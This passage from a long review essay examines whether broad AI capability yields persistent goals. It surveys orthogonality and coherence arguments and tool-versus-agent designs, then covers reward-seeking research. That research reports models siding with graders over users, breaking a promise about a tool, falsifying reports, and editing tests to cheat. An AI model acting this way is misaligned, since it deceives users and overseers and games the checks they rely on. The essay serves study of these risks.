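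Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, and that he could not think of any other sort. His best point is that calling a thought accessible to a machine can mean either that the machine can consider it or that it may also come to accept it. The super-AlphaGo could consider whether keeping promises is better. But greater intelligence makes some false claims harder to accept, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better when it doesn't affect the number of wins, and a clever machine will see this. If "better" means "causes less suffering", the machine may agree but act no differently, because it does not care about suffering.

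Reflection would not usually change a system's final goal either, since the system would judge any new goal by the one it already has. Häggström imagines a machine that wants only paperclips and considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is normally the one it has. But it would switch if, for example, a stronger AI threatened to smash it for refusing and offered it 10¹⁷ paperclips for agreeing.

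He concedes that his reply fails if there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. All three claims are contested, and he doubts that they are all true. Even if they are, people might not be safe, because Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

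Häggström's case that the standard argument can use one sense of "intelligence" throughout is stronger than Müller and Cannon's case that it cannot. The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary is between knowing what will happen and caring about it, and the theorem about world models gives a small mathematical example. The agents in the theorem must know the consequences of actions across their whole environment, which is a wide frame, but they cannot question the goal they receive. A system can therefore be general and still reason purely instrumentally. Müller and Cannon claim that no notion of intelligence is both general enough to be dangerous and instrumental enough to exclude ethical reflection, which seems too strong.

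Their observation that people revise their goals still holds, and it points to an assumption in Häggström's reply. He starts with a machine that has one stable final goal and shows that it would normally keep it, which he admits is somewhat circular. The first step still has to establish whether a trained network has such a goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible from the claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. Häggström's reply supports only the first claim. It removes one reason for confidence, the idea that a clever enough machine would see that it ought to be good, but it doesn't show that the machine would have any particular motive.

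### Four cases

Breadth, autonomy and the persistence of goals come apart in quite ordinary systems.

| System | Breadth | Autonomy | Persistence of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Very narrow | Low: picks each move, but only when someone gives it a position | The same aim in every game, with no meaning off the board |
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow | None: turns a sequence into a predicted structure | None in use |
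| Question-answering model | Very broad | Low: replies and stops | At most the length of an answer |
| Agent running for days | Very broad | High: chooses its steps and uses tools with little supervision | Days, within one task |

The chess engine has the most fixed goal in the table and is also the narrowest system. The protein predictor has no such goal. Training reduced its errors, but in use it takes no steps to make its predictions come true. If biologists adapt it to several new jobs, it becomes broader but still has no autonomy.

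Comparing the question-answering model with the long-running agent is more revealing, because the two can share the same weights. Suppose a company wants its customer records in a new database by Friday. Engineers take the model that has been answering staff questions and connect it to software that stores the instruction, shows it to the model again at each step, keeps notes on the remaining work, and passes the model's commands to the servers. The system now keeps the same goal for four days. The engineers have added autonomy and persistence without changing the model's breadth.

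The question-answering model is a counterexample to the claim that broad capability *implies* a lasting goal, unless producing an answer already counts as pursuing one. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that breadth makes such goals *likely*. People wouldn't put a protein predictor in charge of the database, but a broad model can cope with a missing password or a badly labelled table, which is a good reason to give it longer jobs and check on it less often. Breadth can therefore lead to goal pursuit through the decisions of the people who deploy the system, even if nothing in the model pushes towards it.

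The agent's four-day goal is still the company's goal. If the engineers cancel the job and delete the stored instruction, the agent need not keep any goal involving the database. A goal of the model's own would carry over into unrelated jobs, and experimenters can look for that directly.

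## Whether solving unfamiliar problems requires pursuing goals

Even if a definition of generality leaves goals out, it may be impossible to build a general system without them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who have long warned about advanced AI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a system able to solve hard new problems must already behave as though it wants things. If they are right, the engineers in the database example added less than it seemed, because a model that can get through four days of missing passwords and mislabelled tables would already have most of what it takes to pursue a goal.

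### From obstacles to wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting to new circumstances, whether or not it feels anything (*Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement). Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, it would be natural to talk about its goals, even without knowing how it worked inside.

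The argument runs as follows.

1. Hard new problems take many steps, in a world too large and surprising for anyone to plan every step beforehand.
2. To solve such a problem, a system has to notice when its plan has failed, find another way and head for the same target again. If each setback sent it after something new, it would rarely arrive.
3. Returning to one target past many different obstacles is wanting, in the restricted sense.
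4. Developers train AI systems on harder and harder problems, so they will end up with systems that want things.
5. What a system wants need not be what its developers trained it for or what its users ask for.

Soares finds the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological. He admits that he gives even less argument for the last premise.

Suppose a company gives a system a laboratory, a budget and two years to find a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease. Then a published result that the project relies on fails to replicate, a supplier stops making an essential antibody, and the most promising compound works in a dish but cannot pass from the blood into the brain. A complete plan written in advance would need an instruction for every combination of results, and 20 experiments with three possible results each have 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. It is far easier to build a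 system that looks at the latest result and works out what now gives the best chance of finding a drug. Such a system has to use that goal to choose its next step after every experiment.

Yudkowsky and Soares are not certain that curing Alzheimer's requires this. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also from the supplement, they say that simple drug discoveries might be enough, and that future systems might just have better intuitions about drugs than people do. They think cancer is more likely to need a system with a deep understanding of biology, and that curing ageing would need a dogged, strategic one. The second premise therefore applies above some unknown level of difficulty.

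*The Road to Wanting* explains why broad capability and wanting might grow together. A thermostat can keep a house between 70°F and 74°F, but it can't learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater indefinitely. A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow and goes inside to check before taking it in. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket away during the check forty times, and each time the wasp dragged it back and checked again. In another colony, a wasp stopped checking after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. People face the same trade-off between routines and understanding. A driver who has memorised "sharp left at the gas station" knows one route, while a driver who has learned the street map can plan a route between any two points. Training an AI on unfamiliar problems should favour this more general understanding over memorised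 routines.

This is persuasive, but a system with a world model still needs a goal, and a person can supply it, as the experimenter did in the theorem about world models.

### Whether the goal outlasts the task

Paul Christiano also warns of an AI takeover, but he does not rely on this argument. In a LessWrong discussion of Soares's essay, he pointed out that a system could be good at working out which action produces the most X without wanting X. To tell whether it wanted X, one would have to ask it about Y and see whether it still pursued X.

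Suppose that in month eight the company drops Alzheimer's and tells the system to work on Parkinson's disease. If the system had persisted only because Alzheimer's was its assigned task, it now applies the same ingenuity to Parkinson's. If it had come to want an Alzheimer's drug for its own sake, it might keep ordering the old reagents under new names. The two systems could have behaved identically for seven months, so the company can't tell from the project's success which one it has.

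Another reply in that discussion accused Soares of equivocating on "wanting". If wanting X means only proposing good, adaptable strategies when a prompt asks for X, then anyone can change what the system wants by changing the prompt, but the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what it wants. A third critic brought up chess, which Soares counts as a mild case of wanting because an engine steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. Yet the engine does nothing if someone flips the board over. If the engine wants to win, then wanting in this sense tells us little about how a system will behave outside its task. If it doesn't, then long-term planning does not require wanting.

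A defender of Soares replied that the critics had changed the question. They had shown that a system can solve a problem without wanting *that* solution, while Soares doubts that it can do so without wanting anything. The defender argued that a person who answers a hard question usually has some further reason for answering, and that a sufficiently capable AI would probably have one too. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what training produces, and it doesn't follow from the difficulty of the question.

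Yudkowsky and Soares rely here on a comparison with evolution. People want meals and friends for their own sake, and kept wanting them after inventing birth control, although natural selection could have given them a single overriding desire for descendants and made everything else a means to it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, objects in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that natural selection acted on whole organisms, which had to survive to pass anything on. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks and does not reward the model's own survival. Drexler thinks the breeding of domestic animals is a closer comparison.

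His objection weakens the case for an inbuilt survival drive more than the case for stray goals in general. Selecting for usefulness can still produce unintended behavior, as it did with collies, which farmers bred to be useful to people and some of which herd children. Drexler accepts that AI systems can acquire what he calls "contingent agency" through reinforcement learning, imitation of the people in their training data, or commercial pressure. He denies only that it comes automatically with capability.

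The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects all talk of computers wanting things. In Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), he argues that apparently goal-oriented behaviour is a property of a system's training and not evidence of independent agency. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that the behaviour comes from training, since a goal produced by training would still steer the system, just as an instinct produced by breeding steers a collie. Fortnow is more convincing when he warns against treating our inability to understand a program as a sign that it has desires.

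The argument from obstacles therefore shows that an AI would persist within a hard task, but not that it would keep persisting when the task changes. Persistence within a task already matters for human control, since someone who tries to stop the work midway is one more obstacle. The dispute has also been hard to settle by observation. One of Soares's critics predicted in 2023 that AI could write a novel with foreshadowing without having general goals that carry across situations. Others replied that nobody yet knew how to measure whether such a system was still "tool-like", and that this was almost the whole disagreement.

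### Money pumps

Another argument for stable goals is that an agent without them can be exploited. For example, a purchasing agent might prefer laptop A to B, B to C, and C to A, and be willing to pay £1 each time it swaps a laptop for one it prefers. If it starts with C, a dealer can sell it B for C and £1, then A for B and £1, then C for A and £1. The agent then has the laptop it started with and is £3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump because the dealer can repeat the trades until the agent runs out of money.

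An agent that maximises expected utility avoids the trap. It gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Its preferences follow a single scale, so they cannot be circular. The coherence argument, best known from Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, generalises from cases like this. According to this argument, agents that do not act like expected-utility maximisers waste resources by their own standards, and training removes wasteful behaviour, so advanced AI will act like an expected-utility maximiser. Many writers go on to infer that it will pursue a consistent goal with some zeal.

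The mathematics behind this is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. An agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
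- **Independence:** mixing both options with the same chance of some third thing does not reverse a preference.
- **Continuity:** if an option lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two beats it and some other gamble falls short of it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that the theorem does not mention exploitation. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he goes through the results that people cite for the coherence argument and finds that none of them proves the argument's first premise. He concentrates on completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because if she valued the two exactly equally, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. An agent with a preferential gap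 violates completeness.

Such a gap seems to allow a money pump. She swaps the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, and ends up worse off. She can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, since she never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley shows that an agent with transitive strict preferences and enough foresight about the trades on offer can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences. An advanced system could therefore avoid these losses without being an expected-utility maximiser.

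One critic replied to the post with a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump has no circular preferences, and said this was surely a coherence theorem. Thornley agreed that it was a theorem but thought it too weak, because ruling out circular preferences is much less than establishing all four axioms. The critic still agreed with Thornley on the point that matters for the first step, which is that coherence alone cannot support the case for AI risk. That case also needs a separate reason to expect goal-directed systems.

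Training would also probably leave some exploitable patterns in place. A pattern does not hurt a system's performance in training if no task there exploits it, and the effort needed to eliminate it may improve performance more if spent elsewhere. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences, yet many of them run profitable companies.

Even a perfectly coherent agent need not care about the state of the world. One reply to Soares noted that any sequence of behaviour maximises *some* utility function. For example, the purchasing agent's circular trades are consistent if it values having B at noon, A at one o'clock and C at two. More usefully, an assistant could assign its highest utility to following its latest instruction. It would then be coherent and still drop the Alzheimer's project when told to.

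Katja Grace gives the argument more credit than Thornley does. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she holds that there is some pressure toward such behavior, even if the argument falls short of a proof. She later noted that the pressure may not lead anywhere in particular. Suppose an entity prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its ranking of oranges and pears is inconsistent with its other preferences, and sensibly decides to value them equally. Its preferences still run in a circle. Coherence arguments are therefore weak evidence that capable systems will acquire lasting goals.

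### Why developers build agents anyway

The commercial case for agents does not depend on any of this. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, compares "tool AIs", which only give people information, with "agent AIs", which act. People rarely want information for its own sake. Drivers ask for directions because they want to reach their destination, and investors ask for stock tips because they want to make money.

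People are also slow. If scientists' decisions take a tenth of the time in the Alzheimer's project, no improvement in the AI can make the project more than ten times faster unless someone automates those decisions too. People may eventually make the results worse as well. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer assistance, the human at first improved the play. Gwern recounts that by around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

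Developers have responded to these incentives. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the book's supplement, notes that OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google were all promoting agents in 2025 because users wanted them and investors were excited about them. It also cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI could complete.

But here, as in the database example, people decide whether to make the system an agent, and broader capability only gives them more reason to do so. This matters in practice because a government could require human approval before an AI system orders a dangerous reagent, which would slow agents down without making the underlying model less capable. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may delay the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

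Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can choose so precisely. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* argues that a tendency to do useful work is hard to separate from a tendency to persevere. It adds that when some models behaved lazily, the companies retrained them to push harder. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict that even a huge international effort to train a lazy AI would produce only superficial laziness, which would wear off as developers pushed the system towards feats such as curing cancer. The retraining shows what companies want, but the prediction about laziness is much more speculative, because it concerns systems that reflect on and modify themselves.

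Grace asks how goal-directed a system must be to be useful. Her scale runs from a thermostat, through a device that also opens the windows, to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Only systems near the far end take *every* effective opportunity to achieve their goal. She calls systems that push towards an outcome without doing this "pseudo-agents". All real agents, including people, are pseudo-agents, because maximising utility exactly would take an impossible amount of computation.

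Grace thinks that customers would often prefer a system much less goal-directed than a maximiser. If a slightly wrong goal makes a maximiser do terrible things, even smaller errors in the goal should cause smaller unwelcome surprises, which people will pay to avoid. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She still expects systems to have more agency than would be best for society, since some of the harm will fall on people other than the buyer.

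Her example of a house-tidying robot that runs on a huge set of if-then rules doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because the robot would get stuck whenever it met something its rules didn't cover. A system that manages Walmart's profits is a better example. It forecasts demand and makes strategic plans, as a good executive would, but it doesn't develop nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains. It can handle new problems within a familiar role, and most paid work is like this. The Alzheimer's project may be harder to fit into a role, since the company is paying for ideas that nobody has had.

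### Services with limited jobs

Drexler proposes getting breadth from a collection of systems rather than from a single agent. He presented the idea in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and a report followed in 2019. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and complicated multilingual puns but remains a translation app. The blog Bayesian Investor describes how many such components, each with a goal limited to its own output, could together form a broad system. When people need a new service, they can use other AI services to develop it.

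In the Alzheimer's project, one model would read the literature, another would propose experiments, and a third would look for flaws in the proposals. Scientists would choose an experiment, and a robotics system would carry it out within a fixed budget. In his 2025 essay, Drexler adds that the limits apply to each system's authority and resources, not its intelligence, so a smarter component is better in every role. He says this arrangement reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it.

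Gwern's economic argument applies to the scientists who review the proposing model's plans. If they approve 99 out of 100, someone will suggest letting the model send its plans straight to the robot. The services would then form a loop that proposes, acts, checks and tries again, and the whole loop would be an agent even though none of its components was one. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the suggestion might come from the planning model. If asked for the best plan that uses the company's resources, it could recommend putting a very capable AI in charge, because that AI is one of the resources.

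Gwern also argues that agents will be *more intelligent*, because a system that chooses its own actions can choose what to learn from. For example, an adaptive clinical trial, which assigns patients according to the results so far, can reach an answer with far fewer patients than a trial with a fixed design. His brief proof of the general claim is that an agent can always decline to act and behave like a tool, so with enough experience the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is. The agency involved can also be very limited, as in an adaptive trial, which picks the next treatment and has no purpose once the trial is over.

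### Scientist AI

Bengio, whose warnings single out autonomous agents, proposed a different alternative with colleagues in 2025. A "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and the other would answer questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

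Suppose the data give three theories of Alzheimer's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a drug has a 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 chance of working under each theory, respectively. The drug's overall chance of working is 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.02, or 0.54. The same method applies to drugs, bridges or tax law, so the system could answer questions on any subject its data cover.

The design is meant to exclude goals because the correct answer depends only on the question, the data and the theories, not on what happens after somebody reads it. The system therefore gains nothing by choosing an answer for its effect on the world. Ordinary language models learn to continue text written by people, who have goals, and may imitate those goals along with the prose. Gwern thought the idea that a tool might contain something like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model trained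 only to predict text, could imitate one. A Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence as evidence about the world, including about why someone wrote it. Whether it would be free of goals depends on how closely the trained network matches this design.

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It has CAN$300 million in government money, which is a lot for a non-profit but little compared with what the leading AI companies spend, so a Scientist AI would have to compete with agents that have far more computing power.

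It would also be easy to turn into an agent. A company could ask it each morning which experiment was most likely to lead to a drug, have robots run that experiment, add the result to the data and ask again. The loop would pursue the drug as persistently as any system that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But the goal would be written in the question, so the company could read it, change it to a drug for Parkinson's or stop asking. A goal that a network had learned for itself in training would be harder to edit.

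Bengio and his colleagues expect companies to build agents whatever happens, and propose the Scientist AI as a guardrail for those agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set threshold. Companies would have a commercial reason to use a system without goals, since they could keep their agents. The checks would still take time, and a company in a hurry could raise the threshold.

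## Whether training on many tasks produces one motive across them

The difficulty of a task can explain why an agent persists until the task is finished, but not why it would carry a goal into its next, unrelated job. Training might explain that, and it is the most direct of the proposed links between breadth and a drive. Training reinforces what raises the score, so only spreadsheet tasks reinforce a habit that helps only with spreadsheets, while every task reinforces a motive that helps with all of them. If this difference is large enough, a model trained on many kinds of task could end up with one motive across all its work.

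Researchers have mostly studied whether training on many tasks produces one motive by looking at reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against what users or developers want. Working out what the grader will check can be useful to a model whether it is writing a program or a legal memo. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) uses a more neutral term that covers such motives, "cognitive pattern", for a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, perhaps only in certain contexts. He takes the term from the behavioural selection model, a theory in which training gives more influence to the patterns that lead to high reward.

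### How training spreads traits it does not reward

Soubki and colleagues, who showed that reinforcement learning can strengthen traits the reward does not target, also derived a formula for the change. It turned out to be the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait's average value across generations. For a trait that is visible in the model's answers, it reduces to

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

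Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the factor by which one training update multiplies that answer's probability. Cov is their covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update makes those answers 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2, or 0.1, so flattery rises to 30 per cent. The rise is the same whether the grader rewarded the flattery or the flattering answers scored well for some other reason.

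To test the formula, the researchers trained an open model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and rewarded only correct answers. They then tested it on 512 questions with wrong hints. Versions of the model whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. They had learned to defer to the hint, although deference itself was never rewarded. But the model was tiny by current standards and all the questions were of one kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether the deference would carry over to a different task, such as giving legal advice, as a shared motive would have to.

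A trait also has to appear before training can select it. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait could neither grow nor shrink if none of the possible answers displayed it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to predict how reinforcement learning will change a behaviour, based on how common the behaviour is beforehand and how well the attempts that contain it score. The model's developers used such predictions to suppress needless formatting. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a reward function can evaluate only the motives that a model tries out, so developers may be able to influence the result by shaping what it tries.

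### A toy model of reward-seeking

In March 2026, a post called *Physics of RL* offered a toy mathematical model of when reward-seeking should become dominant. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those where the AI reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning, and those where it just does the task. The outcome depends on how common reward-seeking is at the start, how much better it scores, how fast each approach improves with practice, and how much practice on one task carries over to others.

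The first two quantities work much as they do in biologists' equations for competing types in a population. The post calls the difference in average score between reward-seeking and the ordinary approach the skill gap. In the simplest version, each round of training raises the log-odds of reward-seeking (the logarithm of the ratio of its share of attempts to the remaining share) by a constant times this gap. For example, reward-seeking might occur in 1 per cent of attempts at a coding task and succeed 60 per cent of the time, while the ordinary approach succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the constant is 1 and the gap stays at 0.2, reward-seeking makes up half of all attempts after about 23 rounds.

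Reward-seeking's advantage need not stay at 0.2, because both approaches improve with practice and the more common one gets more of it. The ordinary approach starts with 99 per cent of attempts, and if it closes the gap steadily over ten rounds, reward-seeking levels off at about 2.7 per cent of attempts. Reward-seeking can also win without an initial advantage if it improves fast enough to pull ahead. Either approach can eventually reach a perfect score in the toy model, so a single task may end with either one dominant. In the extreme case, a model could memorise a good action for every training situation and never represent reward.

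When all the tasks are equally related, adding tasks has the same effect as speeding up learning on a single one, but it may speed up some kinds of learning more than others because they transfer better between tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trains on 100 tasks. Each task adds 1 to whatever the model practises on it. It also adds 0.5 to a shared motive on every other task, but only 0.1 to a local skill. The shared motive then receives 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, on each task, while the local skill receives 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. With only one task, both would receive 1. Adding tasks therefore favours the motive in this example, but it would favour the local skill if that transferred better.

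*Physics of RL* also derives a scaling law for the case where reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the training must be for it to win out, and the threshold is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. If making it ten times rarer tripled the number of tasks needed, making it a hundred times rarer would multiply that number by nine. A low starting tendency to seek reward therefore gives only limited protection. Simulations in which some tasks resembled each other more than others gave similar results, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills.

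The conclusion depends heavily on those two conditions, and the post acknowledges that several of its other assumptions are unrealistic:

- Every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, with nothing in between.
- Reward-seeking is a single quantity, though a model might think about graders differently in chat and in coding.
- The contributions from different tasks simply add up.
- Getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help the attempts that involve reward-seeking.
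- Training covers all the tasks at once, without moving from easy ones to hard ones.

The assumption about separate skills is especially odd, since a model that has guessed what the grader will check still has to write the program. According to the post, correcting this assumption would probably make reward-seeking more likely to win. But one commenter argued that the toy model also leaves out the possibility that reward-seeking is useful only on top of skill at each task, in which case training may gain more by improving that skill directly. The commenter added that arithmetic probably transfers very well and is not a motive. This seems to me the toy model's most serious limitation, because varied training favours whatever transfers, and much of that is ordinary competence.

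### Varied training on a fixed budget

In the illustration, the hundred tasks together get a hundred times as much training as the single task. Developers, however, usually have a fixed amount of computing power and must decide how many kinds of task to spread it over. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward.

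Suppose a hundred tasks equally share the training budget of a single task. Each then gets a hundredth of the training that the single task would have had.

| Training | Shared motive, per task | Local skill, per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 tasks, each with a full budget | 50.5 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 100 tasks sharing one budget | 0.505 | 0.109 | 4.6 |

Spreading a fixed training budget across many tasks makes the shared motive weaker than training on one task would, but it weakens the local skill far more. Variety can therefore favour a motive over the alternatives without making it strong. Whether it becomes strong also depends on how much training the developer can afford.

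Van der Weij and colleagues tested the decomposition on several models and training pipelines. Their test checks whether the framework correctly describes the pressures on a trait, and the framework could pass even if reward-seeking transferred poorly in some particular run. To test the prediction about variety directly, researchers could train copies of one model with the same amount of computing power, some on, say, five kinds of task and others on five hundred, then compare how strongly each copy sought reward.

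### Measuring whether a model sides with its grader

Such a comparison needs a way to measure reward-seeking. This is hard because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

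To change what each model believed about the grader's preference, the researchers trained it on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents written as if the new belief were true. The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to copy. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. One model that did recognise the test reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

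One of the preferences concerned quotation marks in Python code, where single and double marks work equally well. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards double quotes while users prefer single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. The researchers' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the difference between the copies the grader gap:

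grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party does not − rate of f when the other party prefers f and the grader does not

Here f is the feature being measured, such as the use of double quotes. If the first copy uses double quotes in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that always used double quotes out of habit would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap. The other party has to want the opposite of what the grader rewards, because otherwise a well-meaning model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

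Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to four checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints were not the public version of o3. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, whichever party it was paired with. Results for the pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later checkpoints had not merely become more responsive to invented documents. The trend was strong in short programming exercises but mixed in a test based on ethical dilemmas and another based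 on longer coding tasks.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. At an early checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 40 per cent of the time and the second 24 per cent. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The gap widened similarly in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

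These results matter only if the method detects reward-seeking, so the researchers tested it on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models that learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on one style choice was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The method did less well on a model trained to please users. In three of four tests that model still slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because its training had not fully overcome the original model's tendencies.

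Something as trivial as coding style was a good test because a model that had only learned to edit test files would have no reason to switch its quotation marks on learning that a grader preferred the other kind. The gap therefore suggests something more general than a set of tricks. But most of the tests involved code, and the o3 experiment compared earlier and later stages of one run rather than narrower and broader runs. Long training on a few kinds of task might have raised the gap just as much. The result is better evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking than that *breadth* of training does.

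### An attempt to repeat the result

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) described a small attempt to repeat the experiment, carried out during a training course. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

This kind of training may not reliably produce reward-seeking, and the o3 run may have had some ingredient that Olmo's lacked. Alternatively, the invented documents may have had too little effect on the model. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. But any failure to replicate could be explained this way, so the possibility of a poor set-up is not enough reason to dismiss the Olmo result.

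Reinforcement learning did affect the Olmo family. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites a comparison of two versions that differed only in about three extra weeks of this training. The version with more training mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be in a test. A model can notice a test without trying to please whoever marks it, so this finding does not contradict vigji's. Together, the two findings suggest that awareness of graders may grow without an increase in reward-seeking. If vigji's result holds up, it refutes the claim that such training always makes a model seek reward more. But one run on each side is too few to show how common the effect is.

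### Good motives can spread too

The toy model applies to good motives as well as bad ones. Trying to do what the user means also helps on many tasks. Where the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, that motive scores as well as reward-seeking, so reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes.

Suppose graders are flawed on 5 per cent of tasks, and on those a reward-seeker succeeds 90 per cent of the time against 50 per cent for a model that does what was meant. Its average advantage across all tasks is 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02. Starting from 1 per cent of attempts, it would need about 230 rounds to reach half, instead of the 23 in the earlier example. Better graders would slow it further. But a developer who adds hundreds of new kinds of task also has to build hundreds of graders, and some will probably be worse than the ones already in use.

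In June 2026, OpenAI tested whether rewarding good traits in some situations would improve a model's behaviour more broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh and colleagues built realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, and rewarded traits including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They then tested the resulting models on more than 50 separate benchmarks, and the models did better on over 80 per cent of them than others trained with the same computing power. Corrigibility is especially relevant here because a general willingness to accept correction is the opposite of a drive to override people.

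Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated the main results outside OpenAI with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The benefits extended to subjects the training had not covered, and the model was better at resisting prompts to adopt a harmful persona. Results on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their training data may not have been good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. So far, the spread of good traits has replicated only in part, as have the measurements of reward-seeking.

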